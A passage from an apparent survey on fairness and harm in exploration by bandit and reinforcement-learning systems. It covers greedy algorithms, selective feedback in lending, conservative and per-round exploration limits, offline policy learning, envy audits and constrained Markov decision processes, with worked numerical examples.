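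If $u$ is the difference between the estimated weights of two arms, then $X^\top u \ge 0$ holds for the people for whom one arm looks at least as good as the other. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much these people vary in the direction where they vary least. If it stays above zero, their results are enough to estimate every weight for that arm. Replacing $u$ with $-u$ gives the same guarantee for the other arm.

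Bastani and colleagues prove that with two arms, covariate diversity and few people for whom the arms are almost tied, the greedy algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. With more arms, or without covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm still succeeds with some probability. But Raghavan and colleagues note that covariate diversity implies each arm is best for a fixed share of people, which excludes the clinic, where one treatment is safer for everybody.

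*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan and colleagues, 2018) uses a different condition. An adversary may choose the features in each round, but every feature then receives a little independent random noise. Under this condition, the greedy algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero, though more slowly when there is less noise. Small random changes to the data therefore remove the cases in which greedy fails.

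Raghavan and colleagues obtained a stronger result by assuming that the features come from a fixed distribution before the noise is added, and that the algorithm updates its estimates in batches. They measure regret averaged over a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the unknown weights. Leaving aside logarithms, they prove that greedy regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2 K^{2/3}\, T^{1/3}}{\rho^2},$$

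where $d$ is the number of features, $K$ the number of arms and $\rho$ the standard deviation of the noise. The earlier bound by Kannan and colleagues grew as $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{1/3}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. But halving the noise quadruples the new bound, so it says little about people who hardly differ.

The proof uses results from varied people in place of experiments that nobody ran. If rewards change in a straight line with age, the average result for people aged 40 and 60 shows what to expect at 50. With enough variety in each batch, the greedy algorithm can reconstruct the results of any trial that another algorithm would have run, so it loses little by skipping that trial.

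The same argument covers the harm that a majority can do to a minority, as in the two-bridges example. Raghavan and colleagues compare the minority's regret when greedy runs on everybody with the lowest regret that any algorithm could give the minority, whether it served everyone or the minority alone. Apart from a small added term, the minority's regret under greedy is at most $Y$ times that minimum, where $Y$ is the number of rounds in a batch. They describe the harm as essentially vanishing because $Y$ grows only with powers of $\log T$. However, $Y$ must also be at least of the order of $1/\rho^2$, which is already 100 when $\rho = 0.1$, so the guarantee could still allow a large difference over a realistic period.

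### How often are real data varied enough?

The best evidence comes from a 2018 study by Bietti and colleagues, who compared bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets from fields such as medicine and language. Bastani and colleagues report that the greedy algorithm had lower total regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of those datasets.

That suggests that many exploring systems explore more than they need to. The result doesn't show that 400 datasets met either diversity condition, since a greedy algorithm can also succeed by luck. The comparison also uses total regret, which can be low even if the algorithm serves a small group badly. In roughly a fifth of the datasets, some exploring algorithm did as well or better, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which kind of problem it had.

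Variety among people isn't enough if the system can't generalise from one person to another. Slivkins and colleagues show that when the system can assume only that similar people get similar results, greedy fails on almost all problems. In the blood pressure example, results from patients over 70 helped patients aged 60 only because the model assumed a straight line.

Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First for operators who don't know whether their data are varied enough. It starts by exploiting and repeatedly tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If an arm isn't getting varied enough trials, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method, though the operator can drop the arm instead of testing it on people. Greedy-First has the same long-run guarantee as algorithms that always explore, and it explores less on average. This seems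 a reasonable default when every choice produces some evidence, but many systems can also choose to do nothing.

### Refusals that never get tested

A doctor can see how a patient responds even to the wrong drug, but a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Similarly, an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Researchers call this selective feedback or the selective labels problem.

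Suppose a bank gains $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, so it lends only to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Nine of its 20 borrowers from one group have repaid, so it estimates the group's repayment rate at 45%. The true rate is 60%, but a sample of 20 would give an estimate this low or lower about one time in eight.

If the bank has no other information that distinguishes these applicants, a greedy algorithm refuses all of them. The estimate stays at 45% whether 100 or 100,000 more people apply. Of every 1,000 applicants it refuses, 600 would have repaid.

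Suppose the bank lends to 100 of them as an experiment. On average, 60 repay and 40 default. Combined with the first 20 loans, that gives an estimated repayment rate of 57.5%, and the bank starts lending to the group. The combined rate has about a 97% chance of being at least 50%. The bank expected to lose $10,000 on the 100 loans, but on average it makes $20,000.

If the bank had made the opposite mistake and estimated 55% for a group whose true rate was 45%, it would have made loans, seen the defaults and stopped lending. Greedy lending therefore corrects errors in applicants' favour but preserves errors against them. Groups with few past loans are the most exposed, because estimates from small samples are more often wrong by a large amount.

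*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version of this for lenders that accept everyone above a strict cut-off and update the cut-off using only the outcomes of people they accepted. Suppose a bank lends to people with credit scores above 700, and all of them repay. Many learning methods change their rule only when they find errors in their data. These data contain none, so the cut-off stays at 700 even if people with scores of 650 would also repay. If the starting rule is too strict and no update accepts anyone the previous rule would have refused, the bank never reaches the best rule.

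### Lending to some people who look risky

Kilbertus and colleagues propose "exploring policies", which give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. One version accepts everyone who looks profitable and a random selection of the rest, with better odds for those closer to the cut-off. The algorithm gives extra weight to outcomes from people who had little chance of acceptance, since each represents many others it refused.

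They tested these policies on records of criminal offenders in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, where each decision was whether to release someone from jail. They ran each method 30 times for 200 steps. A strict cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon made better decisions, and their cumulative results overtook those of the cut-off at around step 100. The exploring policies also produced smaller gaps between white and other defendants, both in overall release rates and in release rates among people with favourable outcomes. However, the researchers had to treat the records as a complete picture of the population, although selective feedback had probably affected those records too.

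A bank might not accept heavy losses in the early rounds. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) presents a method that limits them. The bank caps the share of accepted applicants who default, for example at 15%. It holds its ordinary loans to a stricter limit, such as 10%, and uses the difference to make exploratory loans. If it makes 1,000 ordinary loans and at most 100 default, it can add 58 exploratory ones. Even if all 58 default, that makes at most 158 defaults in 1,058 loans, or 14.9%.

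Keswani and colleagues tested the method on census-type records of about 251,000 white and black Californians, 7% of them black. They counted people with an income above $50,000 as good credit risks. To imitate a biased history, they gave the bank starting data that included 90% of the good risks but only 10% of the bad ones. The bank gained 200 for each good risk it accepted and lost 500 for each bad one. The researchers ran the test for 40 rounds and repeated it 50 times.

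| Method | Average revenue per round (thousands) | Bad risks among those accepted | Racial gap in acceptance of good risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a full random sample, which no lender would have | 75.7 | 14% | 12 points |
| Fairness rule but no deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 11 points |
| Capped exploration, no fairness rule | 71.5 | 15% | 8 points |
| Capped exploration with fairness rules | 74.1 | 15% | 6 points |
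| Exploring policy of Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 12% | 9 points |

Capped exploration with fairness rules narrowed the racial gap and brought in about 4% more revenue than the method that didn't explore. These differences are modest, given that revenue under capped exploration had a standard error of about 12,000. On a much smaller set of German credit records, the two methods had almost the same revenue and the same gap between men and women. The results support only the weaker conclusion that a lender can explore a little without losing money. The method of exploring also matters a great deal, since another exploring method in the test lost money on both datasets.

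Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that applicants shouldn't suffer because a lender's model is uncertain about their group, particularly if the uncertainty comes from past exclusion. One remedy is to accept people whose estimated repayment rate plus a margin for uncertainty exceeds the cut-off, which is the idea behind UCB. The group with nine repayments out of 20 has an estimated rate of 45% and a 95% margin of about 22 percentage points, so its rate could plausibly be as high as 67%, and the bank would lend. A group with 900 repayments out of 2,000 has the same estimated rate but a margin of only 2 points, so the bank would refuse.

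Their own simulations provide little support for the idea that exploration reduces unfairness. They simulated loan applications over ten quarters, with several kinds of bias in the data. Three lenders that explored ended up with much the same profits and gaps between groups as one that never explored. The clearest improvement in fairness came from a method that makes no exploratory loans. It trains the model using estimated gains and losses from refused applicants as well as the observed gains and losses from accepted ones.

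In a wider set of their simulations, however, no method was the fairest under every kind of bias, and the one that had looked best was consistently the least profitable. Exploration that favoured the applicants most likely to repay was the most profitable in nearly every case. Exploring may have made so little difference to fairness because every simulated lender began with a quarter in which it saw all applicants' outcomes, including those of applicants it would have refused. A real lender would not start with this information and would need exploration more.

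### A learned aversion to noisy options

Occasional random exploration may not be enough to remove the bias against options that happened to give bad results. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) studies epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate that shrinks over time. In its simplest example, one option always gives 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have the same average, so a neutral algorithm would choose each about half the time. Haupt and Narayanan prove that under certain conditions, epsilon-greedy's probability of choosing the option that always gives 0 instead approaches 100%.

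This happens because the algorithm corrects overestimates faster than underestimates. When the noisy option's average is above 0, the algorithm uses it in almost every round, and further results soon pull the average back down. When its average is below 0, the algorithm uses it only when exploring, so the low estimate can last a very long time. If the exploration rate in round $t$ is $1/t$, an option that stays behind from round 1,000 to round 1,000,000 gets only three or four trials.

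The proof assumes that one option has a certain reward and that the other rewards are spread symmetrically around the same average. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found a similar but weaker aversion when every option was noisy. This aversion can last for some time even when the noisy option is better. After 1,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy still chose a certain but inferior option more than half the time.

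A bank neither gains nor loses when it refuses an applicant, but its return on a loan is uncertain. If loans to some group are only slightly profitable on average, a few early defaults could therefore lead epsilon-greedy to refuse the group's members for a long time, even though it explores.

Haupt and Narayanan suggest that minorities would suffer more from this because unequal access to credit has made their credit histories more variable. That doesn't always follow. If all loans have the same terms and end in either full repayment or total loss, two groups with the same repayment rate have equally noisy outcomes. The groups would have to differ in some other way, such as how much the bank recovers after a default. The argument seems stronger for recommendation systems, where unusual music or films may get more divided reactions than mainstream ones. People with unusual tastes would then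 see less of what they like.

There are two ways to correct the aversion. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability of choosing that option, which gives more weight to results from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose. Haupt and Narayanan prove that this works for two options with the same average reward, if one always gives the same reward and there is enough exploration. In a simulation with a third option, the bias returned. The other correction adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, and works for any number of options. But UCB can concentrate exploration on one group, so an operator who uses it to protect people from neglect may expose them to more experiments.

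### Is an exploratory loan a benefit or a risk?

Whether more experiments are good or bad for a group depends on what they do to the people in it. A patient who gets an inferior drug is worse off, but someone who gets a loan the bank would normally refuse gets what they asked for, and the bank takes the financial risk. On this view, the unfair burden falls on the people the bank never tries lending to. A group that receives more exploratory loans is better off, so the usual concern about concentrating exploration on one group doesn't apply.

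The argument works well for borrowers who repay. But default can leave a borrower with debts, a worse credit record and perhaps no home. Keswani and colleagues note that wrongly accepting someone can do significant harm to that person as well as to the institution. If a repaid loan is worth $b$ to the borrower and a default costs them $h$, the loan helps them on average only if their chance of repaying is greater than

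$$\frac{h}{b+h}.$$

If a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, the borrower needs a more than 50% chance of repaying to benefit on average, the same as the bank in the example. If a default hurts twice as much, the borrower needs more than 67%. The group's true repayment rate of 60% is then high enough for the bank to profit but too low for the average borrower to benefit. Of 100 exploratory borrowers, the 40 who default lose more in total than the other 60 gain.

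When it makes these loans, the bank also has reason to believe that most will fail, since it estimates a 45% chance of repayment. Applicants may know more than the bank about their jobs and plans, which is a good reason to respect their choice to borrow. But they may also take the bank's approval as a sign that they can afford the loan. If the bank doesn't tell them that it is experimenting, their consent means much less.

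One argument for the experiment is that the people who benefit later belong to the same group as those who took the risk. If 100 loans show that the true repayment rate is 60%, thousands of similar applicants can then borrow. But if the true rate is 45%, about 55 people have defaulted, and the group gains only a more reliable refusal. A limit on the bank's overall default rate doesn't protect these borrowers. In the capped exploration example, all 58 could default without breaking the 15% limit. Smaller loans, or an agreement that the bank will absorb part of the loss, would protect them more directly.

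Exploration can also harm people who aren't part of the experiment. If a bank has a fixed amount to lend, an exploratory loan to one applicant means refusing another who looked more likely to repay. An employer with a single vacancy faces the same choice. In bail decisions, an exploratory release benefits the defendant, but the defendant may go on to harm someone else.

Lee and colleagues also object that random decisions treat similar people differently. Two applicants with identical records may get different answers, which could break European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. Customers may also not accept a lottery as fair. The problem is worse if the bank also turns down some people who look likely to repay. A bank with money to spare can avoid that by accepting all of those people and drawing lots only among applicants it would otherwise refuse. Applicants who lose the lottery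 are then no worse off than under a greedy algorithm.

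## How can a system that makes one-off choices limit harm while it explores?

An operator that explores can still limit how much its users lose compared with the baseline policy, the existing way of choosing. The best-known methods limit the total loss across all users. Others limit the loss in every round or for every person, which protects individuals better but slows learning. A third group learns as much as possible from past records before trying anything new.

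### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. They require that after every round $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $\mu(a_s)$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $s$, $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the share of reward the company is willing to risk. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget for exploration.

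Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the baseline gives each person 0.5 on average. The rule requires only 0.45 per person, so each person who gets the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget. Each person who gets an arm worth nothing takes 0.45 out of it.

The system doesn't know what a new arm is worth, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, assumes the worst. Before each choice it does the following:

1. It finds the arm that UCB would pick.
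2. It adds up the lowest plausible rewards of everyone served so far, and includes the current person as if they had received that arm.
3. If the sum is at least 0.45 per person, the person gets the arm. Otherwise, the person gets the baseline.

At the start, an untested arm could be worth nothing, so nine people get the baseline before the tenth can get something new. The algorithm recalculates each arm's lowest plausible value as results come in. If a new arm does well, its past trials count for more and further trials use up less of the budget.

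A simpler method would be to use the baseline until the budget covered the worst that UCB could do, and then run UCB without any checks. This multiplies UCB's worst-case regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds to it. With $K$ new arms, its regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the cost of caution, which doubles if $\alpha$ is halved. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that respects the limit must sometimes have regret of the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so no cleverer algorithm could avoid this cost. It is smaller when the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm, because people who get the baseline then lose little.

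In a simulation with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one arm had 0.6 and three had 0.4. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. These results assume that each arm's average reward stays the same. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, the reward lost to caution in the paper's analysis rises to the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$.

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the rule to systems that see facts about each person. They proved that their algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the total reward lost to caution stops growing. In simulations with 100 arms, where the baseline was the tenth best, the algorithm stayed within its limit throughout the first 1,000 rounds. The ordinary version broke the limit in many of those rounds,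 especially when $\alpha$ was small.

The operator needs to choose $\alpha$ and know the baseline's average reward, which is realistic if the baseline policy has run for years. Both papers also give versions that learn this average as they run, with regret of the same order. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, notes that such systems can be more cautious than necessary. For example, a hospital may be unsure how ill its current patients are. A standard check estimates the new treatment's results as if the patients were very ill and the baseline's as if they were healthier, although the patients are the same. Cheng's method estimates the difference between the two treatments directly, and in experiments it returned to the baseline much less often.

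The rule also works when users compare options instead of rating them. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) found that two algorithms made to stay within a limit never broke it, while versions without that constraint usually exceeded the same limit. Each user sees two options, and only the better one counts towards the limit. That is reasonable for two films on a screen, since the user can ignore the worse one.

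All these guarantees hold only with high probability. They also rely on the baseline restoring the budget, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this may not happen immediately when actions have lasting effects.

### Who can lose under a limit on the total?

The limit was designed to protect a company's revenue, so it doesn't depend on who receives the rewards. Suppose 1,000 people have each received the baseline, worth 0.5, and this has built up a budget of 50. Then a new option appears that only one group can use, and it is worth nothing to them. Each trial uses 0.45 of the budget, so the budget covers 111 people, all from that group, who each lose 0.5.

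The algorithm would probably use all of that budget. UCB needs about 160 failed trials before it stops ranking the new option above the baseline, if it uses the simplest confidence margin that Wu and colleagues suggest and a 1% chance of error.

More generally, if everyone else keeps getting the baseline, a group that makes up a share $s$ of users can lose a fraction $\alpha/s$ of its reward without breaking the limit. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a group that makes up 20% of users can lose half its reward, and one that makes up 10% can lose everything. Successful exploration lets an even larger group lose everything. If the other users move to an arm worth 0.6, a quarter of all users could get nothing and the total would still be 90% of the baseline. A good learning algorithm would eventually stop using such a bad arm on them, but the limit wouldn't require it to.

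The percentage can also mislead when the reward is the chance of avoiding harm. If the baseline is the clinic's safer treatment, which harms 2% of patients, the average reward is 0.98. A 10% limit allows that average to fall to 0.882, which means harming 11.8% of patients. The clinic could give everyone the treatment that harms 10% and never break the limit. To keep the harm rate below 3%, it would have to set $\alpha$ at about 1%.

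### Limits in every round

A stricter rule requires the expected reward to be high enough in every round, so that good results for earlier users can't make up for a bad option now. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, set a fixed threshold that each choice must very probably meet. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, instead require each choice to have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's in that round. If the baseline's expected reward is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, no user's expected reward can fall more than 0.05 below the baseline.

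A limit in every round makes it much harder to start learning than a limit on the total, which lets the system give the tenth person an option it has no evidence about. With a limit in every round, the system needs evidence that an option is good enough before giving it to anyone. If the options are two unrelated drugs, giving people one will never provide that evidence about the other.

Moradipari and colleagues get around this by assuming that an action is a set of adjustable quantities and that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The system can then make small random changes to the baseline action and use the results to predict what larger changes would do. It mixes the baseline action $x_b$ with a random one, $\zeta$, so that the person gets

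$$(1-\rho)\,x_b + \rho\,\zeta,$$

where $\rho$ is proportional to $\alpha$ and small enough that the expected reward can't fall below the limit. The system takes bigger steps only when it has enough evidence about every quantity, and only to actions that meet the limit under every plausible set of weights.

Small changes give little information. Halving $\alpha$ halves the size of the changes, so the system needs four times as many to estimate the weights equally well. When the baseline may already be close to the best action, the system also has to estimate the weights twice as precisely, which multiplies the number of changes needed by four again. The bound on the number of cautious rounds therefore grows as $1/\alpha^4$, although it grows only logarithmically with the total number of rounds.

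In a simulation with a baseline of 0.5 and $\alpha$ of 0.2, the expected reward was about 0.475 in the early rounds, well above the minimum of 0.4, and rose as the system learned.

The rule limits only expected loss of reward, so it would not prevent harm to every patient in a clinical trial, although Moradipari and colleagues say it would. At the clinic, a 10% limit in every round would still allow every patient to get the treatment that harms 10% of patients. The rule also doesn't stop the system from exploring on the same group every time, though it limits how much each member can expect to lose.

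### Never worse than the safe option

*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) requires that each person's expected reward, given everything the system knows, be at least that of a safe option whose value is certain. The system may still try an option that looks worse than the safe one, but only as part of a lottery in which the same person might get something better.

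In their example, the safe option is worth 0 and four untested options have expected values of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The system can offer someone a lottery with a one-third chance of the option expected to be worth 2 and a two-thirds chance of the one expected to be worth −1. This lottery is allowed because its expected value is 0, the same as the safe option's.

The order of trials matters. Suppose the system first gives people the two promising options on their own, and both turn out to be worth less than 0. It then has nothing to balance a trial of the other two, so it must use the safe option forever, even if one of the untried options is excellent. The chance that both promising options disappoint is only about 0.4% here, but it is much higher when their expected values are closer to 0. Bahar and colleagues therefore use the promising options to balance trials of the others from the start,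 though even the best plan can leave the system unable to try every option.

Once the system has found an option worth more than 0, it can test all the rest, but slowly. If the best option so far is worth 0.5, a lottery can pick the option with an expected value of −2 at most 20% of the time, so each trial takes at least five people on average.

This method needs more prior knowledge than the others. It requires the probability of each possible value for each option, and if those probabilities are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. The analysis also assumes that a single trial reveals an option's exact value, which is far from true of drugs. And the guarantee is only ex-ante, meaning it covers the expected outcome before an option is drawn, so people who draw the worse option can still lose.

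Bahar and colleagues present their rule partly as a remedy for methods that persuade people to explore by withholding results. In the earlier example of such a method, arm 1 might turn out to be worth 0.7, and the recommender would then send the second person to arm 2, which was worth only 0.4 on average. The rule in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Fiduciary Bandits* (2019), would forbid this if arm 1 was the default, because the system must use what it knows in each person's interest, but then nobody would find out whether arm 2 was worth 1.

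### A separate limit for each group

An operator could also keep the rule of Wu and colleagues but give each group its own budget. The table compares the possible limits when the baseline is 0.5 and 100 of 1,000 people belong to one group. Except in the last row, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| What the limit applies to | Most that one person can expect to lose | Most that the group can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
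| Everyone's total reward | 0.5 | 50 |
| Each group's total reward | 0.5 | 5 |
| Each person's expected reward | 0.05 | 5 |
| Each person's expected reward, with no loss allowed | 0 | 0 |

With separate budgets, at most ten members of the group could lose everything, instead of all 100. The system could still try completely unknown options, which is difficult with a limit in every round. But a small group's budget would grow slowly, so the system would take longer to learn about options that only its members can use. The operator would also need to know who belongs to which group, and the division into groups would affect the result, as it does with the Nash rule.

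Pooling results could reduce the delay. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a system that learns what several related tasks have in common, where each task has a known baseline and a limit in every round. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a similar approach for cooperating learners in a network. If each task or learner served a different group of users, every group would have its own limit and still benefit from the other groups' results.

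### Learning from records before acting

Many companies collect data under one fixed policy, use the records to train a new policy, and then decide whether to deploy it, rather than updating their systems after every user. If the existing policy sometimes chooses at random, they can use its records to estimate how other policies would have performed. When the old policy chose an option 10% of the time and a new one would choose it 50% of the time, they count each recorded result for that option five times.

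The quality of the records depends on how the system spreads its random choices across the options. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) look for the most informative policy that keeps a given share of the baseline's expected reward. A common approach is to follow the baseline most of the time and otherwise pick an option uniformly at random. Zhu and Kveton show that this usually wastes trials on options that have already been tried plenty of times.

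Their alternative, called water-filling, takes the same fraction from every option's current share, then gives the total to the rarest options until their shares are equal. In their example, the policy must keep 80% of the baseline's reward.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After taking a fifth from each | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |
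| Baseline mixed with uniform choice | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |

Collecting 100 results on the rarest option takes about 385 people with water-filling and 488 with the usual mixture. Water-filling therefore exposes fewer people to the experiment for a given amount of evidence about that option, while keeping the same guarantee.

If the operator knows nothing about the options, each one must keep at least 80% of its current share, because it might be the only one worth anything. For the same reason, the limit must hold separately for every type of user. Prior knowledge relaxes both requirements, because the policy can offset losses in one place with gains it can rely on elsewhere. Better information about one type of user can therefore leave another with less protection. Suppose there are two equally common types and the baseline gives each an expected reward of 0.5. If the operator knows that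 another option gives one type at least 0.7, the policy could let the other type's expected reward fall to 0.1, and the average would still be 0.4, which is 80% of the baseline.

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents SEA, an algorithm that automates the decision to deploy. SEA trains a new policy on the records while users continue to get the old one. It deploys the new policy only when the lowest plausible estimate of its reward is at least as high as the highest plausible estimate for the old policy. With the paper's settings, the chance that SEA deploys a worse policy at any given time is at most 10%.

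SEA never performed worse than the baseline in tests on three classification datasets and three sets of search results with simulated clicks, but it was slow to improve. On handwritten digit recognition, UCB had made about 106 more correct choices than the baseline after 1,000 rounds, while SEA had not yet deployed anything new. After a million rounds, UCB's lead over the baseline was only about 4% larger than SEA's.

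In the search tests with almost random clicks, SEA never deployed a new policy. This was the right decision on one dataset, where a method that learned from live users fell below the baseline. On the other two, that method improved on the baseline, and SEA's users didn't get that improvement. A version of SEA that compared only the average estimates also never fell below the baseline, and it often learned faster. These tests therefore don't show that SEA's extra caution was necessary, although it might be on harder problems.

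SEA protects only the average reward across users. If a new policy raises the reward of 90% of users from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of the other 10% from 0.6 to 0.2, the average rises to 0.65 and SEA will eventually deploy it. In the classification tests, the baseline also made some random choices to provide useful records. Users who got a bad option that way had already been harmed by exploration, but a comparison with the baseline doesn't count that harm.

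### Options with no records

Past records can't show how good a new song or film is if the old policy never recommended it. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) first tried a method that requires a new policy's lowest plausible reward to stay above 95% of the baseline's. In a simulation based on film ratings, the method never broke this limit, but it hardly ever recommended new films, even when the baseline was worse than choosing at random.

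They then allowed the system to update its policy a few times and applied the limit to the average over all the deployments so far. If the first policy does better than required, later ones can use the surplus to try more new items. They tested this by having the system choose labels for a set of Wikipedia documents. A fifth of the labels were new. The table shows the average of 30 runs, with reward as a proportion of the baseline's.

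| Method | Reward, poor baseline | New items, poor baseline | Reward, good baseline | New items, good baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from records, no limit | 0.84 | 16.7% | 0.56 | 13.1% |
| Baseline, with a random new item 5% of the time | 0.99 | 5.0% | 0.98 | 5.0% |
| Limit, one deployment | 1.09 | 9.1% | 1.04 | 1.1% |
| Limit, five deployments | 1.03 | 10.8% | 0.97 | 2.4% |

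Without a limit, the system fell below 95% of the baseline's reward in every run. With a poor baseline, the new method tried twice as many new items as the simple 5% rule and still improved on the baseline. With a good baseline, the 5% rule tried more new items and earned a slightly higher reward than the version with five deployments. That version also broke the limit in 2 of the 30 runs, although the paper's text reports no violations.

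Carrying over a surplus has the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' budget, because good results for the first policy's users offset losses among later users. The later users then bear the risk, whereas in exploration the earlier users usually do.

### Testing for envy

Exploration can also reveal whether a system is already unfair. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, call a recommender system envy-free if no user would be better off with another user's recommendations. For example, showing women and men different job advertisements would be acceptable if they want different jobs, but unfair to any women who would prefer the advertisements that men see.

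The system's records don't show whether a user would be better off with someone else's recommendations, because they cover only how people responded to their own. The audit therefore sometimes shows a user what the system would have shown somebody else in the same situation. It continues until there is enough evidence to conclude either that the user would be better off with another person's recommendations, or that nobody else's are better by more than a small margin. To avoid auditing everyone, it can test a random sample of users and compare each with a random sample of others.

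The audit applies Wu and colleagues' rule to each audited user separately. At every point, the user's average expected reward must be at least $1-\alpha$ times what their normal recommendations would give. Because the average covers only that user's rounds, other people's good results can't offset that user's bad ones. The rule therefore protects someone who returns many times, although it can leave a one-time user with nothing.

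The auditors don't need to know beforehand how satisfied the user is, but they have to assume that tastes and recommendations stay much the same during the audit. They also need access to the system's internal policies. Do and colleagues leave it to the auditors to meet ethical standards for experiments and to check that showing one person's recommendations to another doesn't reveal private information. If the audit finds envy, it may benefit the user, because the borrowed recommendations were better.

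### When the baseline is unfair

All of these methods except the fixed-threshold one measure harm against a baseline, which is either what people get now or a chosen safe option. If the baseline is unfair, the guarantee preserves the unfairness and doesn't require the system to correct it. Suppose the baseline gives each member of the majority 0.8 and each member of a minority 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a limit in every round guarantees them only 0.72 and 0.36, respectively.

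A limit on the total also allows twice as many failed trials on the minority, who already get less, as on the majority. Giving a worthless option to a member of the majority counts 0.72 toward the limit, while giving it to a member of the minority counts only 0.36.

A poor baseline can help in one way, by making more new options count as safe. If an untested option is worth at least 0.5, a system with a limit in every round can give it to the minority, for whom it would be an improvement, but not to the majority. This is harder for methods that rely on records if the baseline never offered the minority that option.

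Khezeli and Bitar's fixed threshold would give everyone the same minimum, but it is useful only if the system already has an option that meets it for everyone. The envy audit is more practical when some people are already well served. If the audit shows that a user would do better with someone else's recommendations, the operator can make those the user's new baseline before exploring further.

The audit can't help when nobody gets good recommendations, because no user has better ones to envy. And when the baseline refuses a whole group, the strictest limits can make the refusal permanent. For example, the bank that estimated a group's repayment rate at 45%, when the true rate was 60%, gains or loses $1,000 on each loan, so it expects to lose money on any loan to the group. If refusal is the safe option and the bank can't make any loan it expects to lose money on, it can never make the loans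 that would correct its estimate.

A limit on total losses would allow some of those loans. If the bank expects to earn $100,000 from its other customers, a 10% limit lets it risk $10,000. At the group's lowest plausible repayment rate, about 23%, the bank would lose an average of $540 per loan, so it could begin with 18 loans. Good results would raise that lowest plausible rate and allow more loans.

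## How can exploration be kept safe when actions have lasting effects?

In reinforcement learning, actions change the situations that follow, so an action that does no harm at the time can make later harm unavoidable. For example, a patient may feel no worse on the day a doctor stops an antibiotic early, but if the infection returns in a resistant form, there may be no treatment left that works. A safety check based only on that day's result would not detect this risk.

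When actions have lasting effects, safe exploration in RL has to account for failures that may come several steps later. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) uses the idea of a backward reachable set, which contains every state that can lead to a failure within a given number of steps. In some of these states, the failure is already unavoidable. In others, a careful choice can still prevent it, but a random one may cause it.

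### A limit on expected harm

Researchers usually model these problems as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as a patient's condition), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which measures harm separately from reward, and a limit $d$ on that cost. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) define it in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the system looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

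$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t\right] \le d,$$

where $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. If the cost is 1 when a patient suffers serious harm, treatment ends there, and $\gamma$ is close to 1, then the expected cost is roughly the probability of harm. Setting $d$ to 0.01 limits that probability to about 1%.

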